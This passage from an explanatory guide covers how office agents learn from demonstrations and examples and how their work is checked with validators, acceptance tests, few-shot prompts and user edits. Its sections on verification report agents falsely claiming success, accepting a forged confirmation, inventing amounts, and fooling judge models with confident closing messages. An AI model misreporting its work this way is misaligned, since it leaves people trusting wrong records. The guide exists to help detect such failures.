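| 10 very long tasks, mostly building a game | Average score | 76.8% | 81.2% |

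The office tasks come from OSWorkerBench, a set of 100 tasks that the developers built around programs such as Slack, Gmail and Salesforce. The agent attempted each of the 33 tasks three times, and fully succeeded in 17 of 99 attempts without demonstrations and 35 of 99 with them. Progress improved on 28 tasks and fell on four, a far more lopsided split than chance would be likely to produce. But the agent was still unreliable, succeeding in all three attempts on only five tasks.

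In one of these tasks, the agent had to sort six emails from potential customers, then update records, schedule follow-ups and post messages for each promising lead. Without a demonstration, it sorted all six correctly but dealt with only one of the two "hot" leads before declaring the job finished. The demonstration showed the agent that the same steps apply to every lead that qualifies, but not which leads to choose, and the average score rose from 53 to 98 per cent. Across the 33 tasks, demonstrations raised the average number of steps from 173 to 216, largely because the agent stopped too early less often.

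The gain on OSWorld is larger but is weaker evidence about ordinary use. The developers picked 30 tasks that their model had failed but a stronger agent could solve, so there was a lot of room for improvement. On OSWorld as a whole, the model already scored 77 per cent without demonstrations. Some of the original failures were also due to chance. When the developers ran the 30 tasks again without a demonstration, the model succeeded in all five attempts on six of them.

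Demonstrations improved results on 18 of the 30 OSWorld tasks and worsened them on four. Four of the improved tasks went from no successes in five attempts to five, while one of the worsened tasks went from five successes to none. The developers suggest that the agent may have misapplied the demonstrated procedure or followed it when it conflicted with what was on the screen. As in the Google Slides tests by Xing and colleagues, a demonstration can make the agent worse at a task it already does well.

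Most of the demonstrations were also better than a bookkeeper's recording would be. They came from a stronger agent that had done exactly the same task, and people then removed its detours and completed anything it had left unfinished. Such a demonstration can pass on some of the stronger agent's skill.

The more relevant test for the bookkeeper would use a person's recording of one task to guide a different but related one. OSWorkerBench includes 45 such pairs, but the developers tried only ten. Demonstrations helped on balance when the developers repeated the demonstrated part to match the number of items in the new task, but they call the results too unstable to support a main claim. *Work2Skill* provides better evidence that a recording can help when details change, since its written skills helped all four models its researchers tested.

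### Jobs that repeat the same steps

An agent processing many items must repeat the same steps for each one. *OS-Marathon* presents a method called GraphDemo for this. A person demonstrates the job on a few items, and the system stores each step as a point in a graph, with a short description and screenshots. Arrows between the points represent the actions that lead from one step to the next.

Descriptions of all the steps stay in the agent's context as an overview. Each time the agent plans an action, the system finds the demonstrated step that matches it best and adds the screenshots for that step and its neighbours. Because the system searches by planned action instead of going through the steps in order, it can retrieve the same steps again for the next receipt.

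Wu and colleagues tested GraphDemo with an agent built on GPT-5, and the share of items the agent handled correctly rose from 25.3 to 41.2 per cent. A weaker model, GPT-5.4 mini, improved from 7.4 to 18.7 per cent. Completing a whole job is much harder than handling a single item. GPT-5.4, working without a demonstration, handled 51.4 per cent of items correctly but completed only 11.5 per cent of jobs, compared with 82.6 per cent for people.

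Starting a fresh agent for each item, so that none had a long job to remember, lowered the success rate on items from 25.3 to 16.0 per cent. In one expense report, an agent removed receipts that earlier agents had uploaded, couldn't find the files again, and gave up. The next agent found all the amounts already filled in, assumed that it only had to upload a receipt, and reported success. Adding GraphDemo raised the rate to 27.4 per cent, still well below the result for a single agent with a demonstration.

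GraphDemo can't force the agent to follow the demonstration, and a recording of a successful run is little help to an agent that has made a mistake. The bookkeeper therefore needs a way to detect mistakes that works even if the agent didn't follow the steps.

### Why the agent's report is not enough

Agents often report success when they have failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed runs by eight model families in simulated customer service. In a little under half of the airline and retail failures, the agent claimed to have completed the job. In technical support for phones, where the simulated customer could also check whether the problem was gone, the agent did so in only 3 per cent of failures. This suggests that an independent check makes false claims rarer, though the evidence comes from only one setting.

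The problem gets worse when something unexpected happens. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on websites that researchers had altered to cause difficulties. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared almost every run finished, but between 54 and 85 per cent of those runs had failed. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged confirmation, and declared the return complete without checking the order's status, which would have exposed the forgery.

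Asking a second model to review the run is unreliable. Advani gave five models the full conversations and asked whether the agent had completed the task. The probability that a judge rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one was at most 0.65, even when the judge had the full task specification. Guessing would give 0.5. The judges tended to treat confident closing messages as evidence of success. These were older models, and newer ones may be harder to fool, but a transcript still mostly records what the agent did and said, and the check has to establish what is now in the accounts.

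Checking the records directly can also help the agent while it works. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that programming agents overlooked their own mistakes in 76 per cent of cases, yet solved 72 per cent of their tasks because software tests caught the errors. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19 per cent of tasks. The office software they used gave much less feedback about whether a fix had worked.

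### Four ways a run can end

A *validator* checks the final state of files, records or applications to decide whether a run succeeded. *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) used validators to test agents on 28 tasks in Windows programs, including software for dental practices, clinics and payroll. Each task had a specified starting state, a goal, and rules for which changes were allowed or forbidden. Every run began on a fresh virtual computer, and the validator compared the computer's state before and after.

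They then combined the agent's report with the validator's result. For the bookkeeper's invoices, the four outcomes might look like this:

| | Records are acceptable | Records are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent reports success** | *Valid success*: the bill is correct and the manager has the invoice | *Invalid success*: the agent says it has finished, but the bill is for $24 instead of $240 |
| **Agent fails or stops** | *Valid failure*: the agent couldn't open the supplier list and changed nothing | *Invalid failure*: the agent saved a bill with no amount and then gave up |

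An invalid success can do much more harm than a valid failure, because nobody knows there is anything to fix. After a valid failure, the bookkeeper only has to enter the invoice by hand.

One dental task was to add a new patient. The agent reported success and returned a plausible record with the patient's personal and insurance details. But the validator found that the insurance number in the database was 4212505 instead of 1234567890. Someone reading the agent's report would have had no reason to look for the error, which might not have surfaced until an insurer rejected a claim.

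### Steps from an expert and steps from a recording

The same tests show how much an agent can lose when its instructions come from a recording. In one condition, the agents followed steps that experts had helped to write. In the other, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the steps from a single screen recording of an expert doing the task correctly. Everything else stayed the same:

| Agent's model | Valid successes, expert's steps | Valid successes, recorded steps | Harmful side effects, expert's steps | Harmful side effects, recorded steps |
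|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 50.0% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 53.6% | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.4% | 46.4% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.9% | 25.0% | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 7.1% | 10.7% | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Opus 4.6 completed eight fewer tasks with the recorded steps, and its valid failures rose by eight, from three to eleven, so the poorer instructions mostly made it stop without doing damage. Three other models each completed five to seven fewer tasks, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

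The figures for side effects are less certain. Each model attempted each task once under each condition, so 10.7 per cent is three of 28 tasks, and a repeat could easily give two or five. The side-effect category also covers every invalid outcome, including runs where the agent changed nothing but reported a wrong value. Equal percentages are therefore weak evidence that recorded steps are just as safe.

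GPT-5.4 caused no side effects but completed only one task. An agent that always gives up would also cause none, so Reintjes and colleagues recommend reporting completion and side effects together. GPT-5.4 was the strongest agent in *OS-Marathon*, so its poor result here may be due more to the software that connected it to Windows than to its ability.

A model wrote the recorded steps from video alone, with mouse clicks highlighted, and nobody corrected its draft. A bookkeeper could use a recorder that also logs keystrokes and then check the written steps, which might prevent some of the failures. But the researchers supplied the goal, the values that could vary and the validators, and a bookkeeper's recording of the morning's invoices would contain none of these.

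### What a validator should check

A check needs to cover the contents of a result as well as its existence. *DevicesWorld* (2026) analysed runs in which agents operating several devices wrongly declared a task complete. In 41 to 58 per cent of those runs, depending on the agent, the file, record or setting existed but its contents were wrong. The agents had often confirmed that a file was there without opening it. For the bookkeeper, a validator that only counted new bills would accept a $24 bill entered for a $240 invoice.

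A validator also needs to check that nothing else changed. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports that its validators would accept a run that created the requested record twice. Such duplicates were rare, occurring on two of 200 tasks for one agent and none for another, but a duplicate bill could lead a firm to pay a supplier twice.

Nobody can list every unwanted change in advance, so *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends a separate search through the run for actions that nobody requested, such as adding an extra item to a shopping cart. Comparing the accounts before and after the run can also reveal unwanted changes to them. It would miss an email sent to the wrong person, so the bookkeeper has to check the Sent folder as well.

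Validators can be wrong too. UI-Mate audited automatically written validators for its training tasks and found that about 18 per cent didn't match the instructions, even after passing an earlier filter. Some rejected correct results, while others made meaningless checks or examined the wrong thing. For OSWorkerBench, UI-Mate tested each validator on prepared final states. The validator had to give zero to an untouched starting state and full marks to a correctly completed one. UI-Mate also introduced deliberate errors, such as wrong values and unrequested actions, and checked that the score fell as expected.

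### Testing the invoice agent

An *acceptance test* is a trial that an agent must pass before anyone relies on it. The bookkeeper should run it with a test mailbox and a copy of the accounts, and replace the manager's address with their own, because nobody can take back an email. It makes sense to start with the pile from the recording, because if the agent can't repeat the demonstrated job, the bookkeeper won't be able to tell much about what it learned by trying harder cases.

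The bookkeeper can then change one thing at a time, restoring the copy after each run:

| Test | What changes | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Changed value | A $185 invoice from a new florist replaces Ostrow's | A $185 bill for the florist, and one email to the manager |
| Changed count | The pile has seven invoices instead of four | Seven bills, with no invoice missing or entered twice |
| Exception | Deane Stationery sends a credit note | No new bill, and a question to the bookkeeper |
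| Missing item | An email arrives without its invoice attached | No bill, and a message that the invoice is missing |

Changing the value shows which details the agent copied from the recording. If Ostrow's name or the $240 appears in the new bill, no one made it a parameter. To test the limit, the bookkeeper could add invoices for $999 and $1,000 from known suppliers.

The count of changed items matters because agents often stop early. In one *OS-Marathon* task, GPT-5.4 entered only two of five supporting documents in an insurance form before starting the accompanying email, which it never sent. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which collects users' complaints about agents, includes one about an agent that left one of 15 files unchanged but reported changing it. A count catches such omissions, which are easy to miss by eye.

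The bookkeeper should check what the agent did with the exception, even if it says it can handle credit notes. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) identified 71 claims in which an agent said its program would handle a condition that it didn't handle. In one case, the agent had to create the same database indexes for new, rebuilt and recovered tables. After two tests passed, it said everything was complete, but its program skipped the indexes for tables that already had a certain kind of key.

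The test with the missing item checks whether the agent invents information. An agent in *OS-Marathon* clicked on "Upload Receipt" before it had read any receipts, then filled in the expense form with a plausible but made-up date and amount. The bookkeeper's agent might likewise enter the amount from the supplier's previous bill when no invoice is attached. Stopping to ask counts as a pass in this test and the one with the credit note, but not in the other two, because there the agent has everything it needs.

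Before each run, the bookkeeper should write down the expected result. For a pile of seven invoices, three of which the manager should see, the validator could be:

```
1. There are exactly 7 new bills. Each matches one invoice
   in supplier, amount and date.
2. The Sent folder has exactly 3 new emails. Each went to the
   right address with the right invoice.
3. Nothing else in the accounts has changed, except that new
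   suppliers may now be in the supplier list.
```

With seven invoices, the bookkeeper can do most of this by hand. With many more, a short program could compare exported lists of bills and emails. Either way, the validator should fail on the untouched copy, pass on a copy the bookkeeper has completed by hand, and fail again after someone changes one amount or duplicates one bill in that completed copy.

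A single pass is weak evidence, because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. On one OSWorld task, UI-Mate without a demonstration succeeded on the first and fifth attempts and failed on the three in between. Even an agent that fails 26 per cent of the time has about a one in twenty chance of passing ten runs in a row (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The bookkeeper should repeat the tests and keep checking real piles after the agent passes.

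A real pile of bills has no list of expected results, but a program can apply the written rule to the new bills. Every bill of $1,000 or more, and every bill from a new supplier, should have a matching email in the Sent folder. This check will catch an agent that breaks the rule. But if the bookkeeper forgot to mention new suppliers, the agent and the program will both follow the incomplete rule, and the invoice from Ostrow, a new supplier, will pass every check without reaching the manager.

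## Putting example outputs in a prompt

A program can't easily check whether a report reads the way a manager likes. Instead of describing everything that makes a good report, a person can show the agent a few finished samples. Putting a handful of examples in a language model's prompt, so that it continues the pattern without retraining, is called *few-shot prompting*. A prompt with no examples is *zero-shot*.

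If a prompt contains three reports that each open with the date and a total, the model will probably open a fourth report the same way. It can copy the format, length, tone and labels of the examples, and can sometimes infer the rule that produced them.

Google's *Prompt design strategies*, a guide to its Gemini models, includes a prompt that gives two explanations of how snow forms and asks for the better one. Without examples, the model picked the longer explanation and gave a reason. Google then added two example questions for which the shorter explanation was marked as the answer. Although the prompt never stated a preference for shorter explanations or for omitting reasons, the model now picked the shorter explanation, and it gave no reason because the examples had none.

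### One report, three prompts

Suppose the bookkeeper wants the agent to write the manager a report on each day's invoices. The first version of the prompt has no example:

```
Write today's invoice report for the manager.

<invoices>
(today's list: supplier, amount, paid before or new)
</invoices>
```

This leaves almost everything open. The agent could write a full page with a greeting, a table of every invoice and some advice about cash flow, and it would have followed the instruction. The bookkeeper therefore adds the report from the day Ostrow's invoice arrived:

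```
<example>
2 March: 4 invoices, $3,245. Two need your approval.
- Northgate Roofing, $2,600
- Ostrow Catering, $240 (new supplier)
</example>
```

The agent can now see that the report is short, that it names only the invoices the manager has to approve, and that a new supplier gets a note in brackets. But Northgate comes before Ostrow by size, in the alphabet and in the pile, so the agent can't tell how to sort the list. The third version adds two reports from different kinds of day:

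```
<example>
3 March: 3 invoices, $410. Nothing needs your approval.
</example>
<example>
4 March: 6 invoices, $7,060. Three need your approval.
- Tully Heating, $4,800 (new supplier)
- Burnside Signs, $1,200
- Fenn Locksmiths, $180 (new supplier)
</example>
```

| Question | No example | One example | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long is the report? | Open | One line, plus one per approval | The same |
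| What if nothing needs approval? | Open | Open | One short sentence |
| In what order are the invoices? | Open | By size, by name or by arrival | By size or by arrival |
| What is the limit for known suppliers? | Open | At most $2,600 | At most $1,200 |

The last two rows stay partly open because the samples are outputs only. The agent can't see the order in which the invoices arrived or which ones the report left out. Adding the input for 4 March helps with both:

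```
In order of arrival: Fenn Locksmiths $180 (new), Palmer Print $700,
Tully Heating $4,800 (new), Burnside Signs $1,200,
Deane Stationery $60, Kerr Cleaning $120
```

Fenn's invoice arrived first but comes last in the report, so the invoices are sorted by size. Palmer's $700 invoice isn't in the report, so the limit must be above $700. That still leaves 500 possible whole-dollar limits, so the bookkeeper should put the exact limit in the instruction.

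### What the early experiments found

Brown and colleagues (2020) made the method widely known with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3 with no examples, with one, and with many, usually 10 to 100. On a set of trivia questions, its accuracy rose from 64.3 per cent with no examples to 68.0 with one and 71.2 with many. When it had to supply the last word of a passage, it scored 76.2 per cent with no examples, 72.5 with one and 86.4 with many. Several completed passages show that exactly one word is missing, which is unclear from an unfinished passage alone. One example seems to have been too few for GPT-3 to recognise the pattern.

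Other researchers soon found that GPT-3 also picked up patterns nobody intended. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao and colleagues (2021) gave it four film reviews labelled positive or negative and had it label others. Depending on the order of these four reviews, its accuracy ranged from 54 per cent, close to guessing, to 93 per cent. The model favoured labels that were more common in the prompt or nearer its end, so two positive reviews followed by two negative ones made it answer "negative" too often.

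Zhao and colleagues corrected for this by giving the model a meaningless input such as "N/A", measuring its bias toward particular labels, and adjusting its other answers to offset that bias. This raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu et al., 2022) tested all 24 orders of four examples. Some orders came close to the best known results, while others were no better than chance. An order that suited one model often didn't suit another. The paper's method for choosing an order without extra labelled data improved results by a relative 13 per cent across 11 classification tasks.

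*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022) replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones. Across 12 models, performance usually fell by no more than five percentage points. Correct labels mattered less than whether the examples showed the possible labels, the kind of text to expect, and the format of the answer. Apparently, the models could already judge a review, and the examples indicated which task to do.

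Later work limited this conclusion. Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, found that how much correct labels matter depends heavily on the task and the prompt. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed every label, so that good reviews were labeled "negative". Small models mostly ignored the reversal, while large ones followed it. A more capable model is therefore more likely to learn a firm's unusual use of a word from the examples, such as "urgent" meaning "due this month" at the bookkeeper's firm.

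Once models could read much longer prompts, researchers could supply far more examples. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds and sometimes thousands of examples. Results improved on many tasks, and enough examples could override the model's usual behavior, for instance by getting it to follow labels whose meanings the researchers had reversed. On one set of news summaries, however, quality declined after about 50 examples, and the model began to invent dates and times. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) concludes from Agarwal's results that, in general, the best number of examples is often smaller than the number a model can take in.

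### Examples and reasoning models

Worked examples once greatly improved how well models solved problems. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues put eight maths problems with written-out reasoning in a prompt for Google's PaLM model, a method they called chain-of-thought prompting. PaLM's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 17.9 to 56.9 per cent. Developers have since trained *reasoning models* to write out long working before answering, so these models do this without an example.

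Examples in a prompt can make a model's outputs worse. DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), warned that few-shot prompts lowered performance, and the company tested the model without them. One possible explanation is that the usual examples, which people wrote for weaker models, were worse than the model's own reasoning.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested this explanation with much better examples. For each test question, they chose the most similar problems that DeepSeek-R1 had solved and included its full reasoning. They gave these examples to five reasoning models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. On problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, accuracy fell by roughly 6 to 16 per cent with one example and by up to 35 per cent with three. On graduate-level science questions, it fell by 4 to 8 per cent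 with three examples.

In one problem, the model had to choose chairs so that no chosen chair had two chosen neighbours. The example dealt with forbidden pairs, and the model applied a stricter rule that no two chosen chairs could be adjacent. It copied the example's content instead of its method, which was to list every forbidden arrangement.

Wang and colleagues reduced such errors by having the model work in three separate steps. It first compares the example with the new problem, then writes down the ideas that carry over as a general instruction, and finally solves the problem without seeing the example. GPT-4.1 solved 48 per cent of the AIME problems this way, compared with 34 per cent when it answered directly.

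Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, compared examples from different sources. They used GSM8K and three small models from 2024. Mathstral specialises in mathematical reasoning, while Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 are general models, though Qwen2.5 is also strong at reasoning. This table shows each model's accuracy without examples and its best score with up to 16:

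| Model | No examples | Examples from the dataset | The model's own solutions as examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral | 83.8% | 74.2% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 88.6% | 87.6% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 67.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% |

Mathstral lost almost ten points with the dataset's examples and almost nothing with its own. Pushkin and colleagues argue that adapting to the style of someone else's examples distracts a model from the problem. The paper's text describes a loss of about five points for Qwen2.5, but its table includes a better score with examples, which reduces the loss to one point. Llama gained 13 points from the dataset's examples. It gained slightly more from the words "Let's think step by step", which raised its score to 81.4 per cent without examples.

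An unfamiliar style can't be the whole explanation. Two of the models Wang and colleagues tested had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so its style was familiar to them, and they still did worse. But Wang and colleagues also chose examples that closely resembled the test questions, which may have encouraged copying.

Other studies also found that stronger models gain less from examples. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that eight worked examples rarely improved results compared with using none, however the researchers selected them, and mainly helped to align the format of the answers. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested reasoning about general statements that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". Examples raised Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy by 25 points and that of an early GPT-4o by 16, but made little difference to most of the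 best models. In *Absurd World* (2026), which sets problems in absurd versions of the real world, a later version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 100 per cent without examples and between 88 and 98 per cent with them.

All these models are older and weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. Since the benefit shrinks as models improve, there is little reason to expect current models to need worked examples for ordinary arithmetic or logic.

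### What a model can't work out for itself

Examples helped DeepSeek-R1 a great deal on another kind of task. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tested it on sorting Amazon reviews into five levels, from very negative to very positive. Its accuracy rose from 76.8 per cent with no examples to 91.3 per cent with 30, and adding more brought no further improvement.

A likely reason is that no one can work out by reasoning alone where "positive" ends and "very positive" begins. Someone has chosen the boundary, and the examples show where it is. A maths problem, by contrast, has the same answer whoever sets it. The manager's report is more like the reviews, because no one could work out by reasoning alone that this manager wants the largest invoice first.

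An example can show a model how to solve a problem or what a particular person or firm wants. Examples of the first kind become less useful as models improve, but the second kind remains useful because a better model still doesn't know those preferences. This distinction fits the results, but most of the experiments don't test it, since researchers usually choose tasks whose answers don't depend on the user.

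Pushkin's study includes one such preference by accident. Each solution in the dataset ends with four hash marks and the answer, and one scoring program accepted only answers in that form. With a single example, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0 per cent. When the researchers prompted it separately for the final number, it scored 86.9 per cent, so it had solved most of the problems but hadn't treated the hash marks as a requirement. Its original score rose to 52.8 per cent with four examples and 81.1 per cent with sixteen, but one example and a written instruction about the format raised it to 83.3 per cent.

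An example output shows a feature without showing that it is required. Newer models may copy an example's format more readily, but they still have to infer whether the person cares about it.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google advise

The three companies' guides differ on how readily to use examples. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.1, calls them "one of the most reliable ways" to control format, tone and structure. Google recommends always including them. OpenAI encourages them less. Its older *Reasoning best practices* suggested trying a prompt without examples first, and *Using GPT-5.6* recommends shorter prompts in general.

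| Company | When to include examples | Which and how many |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To control format, tone and structure | Three to five that are relevant and varied |
| OpenAI | When they "encode a product requirement or correct a measured gap" | No number given; remove repeated ones |
| Google | Always | A few, varied but in the same format |

OpenAI supports its advice with its own tests of coding agents. Shorter system prompts (the standing instructions an agent receives) raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 per cent and cut the number of tokens by 41 to 66 per cent. These prompts had fewer repeated instructions and simpler tool descriptions as well as fewer examples, so nobody can tell how much removing examples contributed. *SkillsBench* has the same limitation because it compared agents with and without whole skill files. The evidence about examples is much better for maths prompts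 than for the files that agents use for office work.

The three companies disagree less than they seem to. A sample of the manager's report shows the model what OpenAI would call a requirement, so all three would probably keep it in the prompt. *Using GPT-6.2*, OpenAI's newer guide, has no general advice on few-shot prompting, but it does recommend giving the model a reference image for visual details that are hard to describe. Like the sample report, the image conveys a preference that is hard to put into words.

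Google gives conflicting advice on whether examples can replace instructions. *Prompt design strategies* says users can remove instructions if the examples are clear enough. *Include few-shot examples*, which Google wrote for its cloud customers, recommends always adding clear instructions, because the model might otherwise pick up an unintended pattern. The second piece of advice is safer, since the bookkeeper's samples fitted 500 different limits even with three reports and one day's invoices.

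### Choosing and marking the examples

The number of examples should depend on how much the correct output varies. One is often enough to show a layout. The daily report needs three because it takes a different form when there is nothing to approve. Judgements on a scale may need dozens, as the Amazon reviews did. Anthropic once advised that "more examples = better performance", but Google warns that too many can make a model follow them too closely.

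The examples should cover the different forms the output can take, rather than all come from similar cases, such as three busy days in a row. If the output is a label, such as "forward" or "file", each label should appear about equally often, to avoid the bias Zhao and colleagues found. Picking only the cases most similar to the new one isn't always best. In *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success* (2025), random examples did better than the most similar ones on six of seven sets of reasoning problems and equally well on the seventh.

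Google finds that showing an agent a pattern to follow works better than showing it one to avoid, which is a reason to leave bad reports out of the prompt. The report for 3 March, when nothing needed approval, is a good example because it shows the correct output for a quiet day. It stops the agent from always looking for something to list.

The order of the examples probably matters less than it did for GPT-3, but its effect is easy to check. The bookkeeper can run the same invoices twice, reversing the examples the second time. If the report changes in a way the manager would care about, the written instruction should specify whatever changed. Mixing examples from different kinds of day also avoids ending with several of the same kind.

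Outputs alone can convey tone and layout. If the agent has to select or sort information, it also needs the inputs, because otherwise it sees the result of a decision without the alternatives. A bookkeeper who no longer has the original invoices may have only a few outputs to give, and then has to explain in the instructions how the items were selected.

Reasons should be short and specific to the decision. The two words "new supplier" after Fenn's name explain why a $180 invoice is on the list. Anthropic suggests presenting a worked example as a problem, a method and the expected answer, but notes that general instructions often produce better reasoning than a hand-written list of steps. The bookkeeper doesn't need to show the agent how to add up six invoices.

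The prompt should also distinguish the features the agent must copy from those that are incidental to the samples. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all recommend tags like the ones above to separate the examples from the instructions and the new data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises keeping words like "must" and "never" for real requirements, such as a field that every output needs. If the bookkeeper wrote "must" beside every feature of the report, the agent couldn't tell which ones had a good reason behind them.

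With those decisions made, the prompt might be:

```
Write today's invoice report for the manager.

An invoice needs approval if it is for $1,000 or more, or if the supplier is new. Every invoice that needs approval must be listed, largest first.

Follow the layout and length of the examples. The wording can vary.
Take all names, dates and amounts from today's invoices.

<examples>
(2, 3 and 4 March, each with its invoices and finished report)
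</examples>

<invoices>
(today's list)
</invoices>
```

Google's guides to Gemini 3 disagree about where the requirements should go. *Prompt design strategies* puts essential ones at the beginning, but Google advises cloud customers to put the most critical restrictions last, because the model may drop them from a complex request if they come too early. The position is unlikely to matter much in a prompt this short, but the bookkeeper could test both in a long one.

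The examples and the instructions also have to agree. If the manager raises the limit to $1,500, the bookkeeper should change the figure in the instruction, take Burnside Signs out of the example report for 4 March, and change "Three need your approval" to "Two". The firm has paid Burnside before, so its $1,200 invoice would no longer need approval. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive than earlier models to what it reads in skill files, and that conflicting guidance there can make it stop before the work is done.

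## Turning corrections into lasting instructions

Even with a good prompt, the agent will sometimes write an email that the bookkeeper has to fix before sending. The correction is valuable because it shows where the agent went wrong, whereas much of an ordinary recording shows things the agent would have done correctly anyway. It also gives the agent both the version the bookkeeper rejected and the one they accepted. An old email from the files contains only the accepted version, so the agent can't see what the bookkeeper would have objected to. Corrections take no extra effort, since the bookkeeper has to fix the email anyway.

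### One edit with four meanings

Suppose the agent asks the manager to approve Ostrow's invoice:

```
Please approve the attached invoice for $240 from Ostrow Catering,
which is for lunch at the staff meeting on 27 February.
```

The bookkeeper deletes everything after "Ostrow Catering" and sends the email. The agent can see what changed but not why. The bookkeeper may want all emails to be brief, or may think that emails don't need to explain attached invoices. Perhaps only the manager doesn't need the explanation. Or the manager may have been at the lunch, in which case the edit doesn't apply to any other email.

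A second email can separate most of these meanings if it goes to someone else and includes another detail the reader could do without. Later that day, the agent writes to the firm's outside accountant:

```
Here is the $240 invoice from Ostrow Catering, which is for lunch
at the staff meeting on 27 February. Do let me know if you have
any questions.
```

| What the first edit meant | What the bookkeeper does to the accountant's email |
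|---|---|
| Keep emails brief | Deletes the lunch and the last sentence |
| Never explain what an invoice is for | Deletes only the lunch |
| Don't explain it to the manager | Changes nothing |
| The manager already knew about this lunch | Changes nothing |

If the bookkeeper changes nothing, the next request to the manager can show which of the last two meanings is right. Suppose that request includes a note that Fenn's $180 invoice is for new office locks. If the bookkeeper deletes that note too, the manager probably doesn't need explanations in general.

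An unchanged email is weaker evidence than an edited one, because the bookkeeper may have sent it in a hurry. In *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) point out that an unedited draft may match all of a person's preferences or only most of them. The draft also influences the edited version, which may keep phrases the person would never have chosen.

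### Inferring a written preference from edits

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, introduced PRELUDE, a framework in which an agent infers a written description of what a user prefers from the user's edits. Their method, CIPHER, works like this:

1. When a new request arrives, CIPHER finds the one or five most similar earlier requests and retrieves the preference stored with each.
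2. If there are several, a language model combines them into one description, such as "bullet points, brief".
3. The model writes a draft with this description in its prompt.
4. The user edits the draft.
5. If the changes are small, CIPHER stores the description it used with the new request. Otherwise, the model writes a description that would explain the edit, and CIPHER stores that.

CIPHER therefore stores one explanation after each edit. For the Ostrow email, it might store "brief, no background" without testing that against the other three meanings. Later edits can add different explanations, which the model combines with the earlier ones.

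Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 summaries and 200 emails. GPT-4 simulated the user, with hidden preferences that depended on the source of the document. These included bullet points for Wikipedia pages and stories for young children based on news articles. Without learning, the simulated user's edits came to about 48,300 tokens for the summaries and 31,100 for the emails. The version of CIPHER that did best on summaries reduced their total by nearly a third, to 33,000, and reduced the editing of emails by 68 per cent. A different version did best on emails, reducing their total by 73 per cent, to 8,400.

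Storing preferences by context was essential. Two simpler methods inferred one preference for all kinds of document, and on summaries they increased editing by at least 20 per cent compared with no learning.

Only a small part of the evaluation involved people. Seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries, one from CIPHER and one from a model with past edits in its prompt, and preferred CIPHER's in 11. In a separate test, three people edited summaries to fit a stated preference. They left 60 per cent of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77 per cent when the model was given the preference.

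Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues improved on CIPHER with PROSE, which learns from texts the user wrote independently. PROSE writes its own version of each text, compares it with the user's, revises its description of the user's preferences and tries again, up to five times. It then splits the description into parts and drops any part that the user's other texts don't support. This would help with the Ostrow email, because PROSE would drop a rule against explaining invoices if the bookkeeper's other emails explained them.

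They scored each method on a scale from 0, for a model given no information about the user, to 100, for one given the user's true preferences. CIPHER scored about 40 and PROSE 73. Putting the user's texts in the prompt scored 84, and adding PROSE's description to them scored 88. The check against other texts contributed less than two points. A written description still takes only about a tenth of the space that examples do, and the user can read and change it.

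### Training the model on a few samples

A developer can also train the model itself. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) presented DITTO, which needs fewer than ten samples from a user. DITTO first trains the model briefly on the samples, then has it write its own versions for the same tasks. It assumes that the user's sample is better than any of these. Further training makes the sample more probable and the model's versions less probable, and the cycle repeats with fresh versions from the updated model. DITTO also assumes that the model improves each time, so it ranks later versions above earlier ones:

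user's samples > latest versions > earlier versions > first versions

A handful of samples thus produces many comparisons. Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO with seven texts from each of 20 authors, and GPT-4 judged which outputs sounded more like the author. DITTO, using the small model Mistral 7B, won 77 per cent of the time against other methods. Few-shot prompting won 44 per cent of the time with the same model and 59 per cent with GPT-4.

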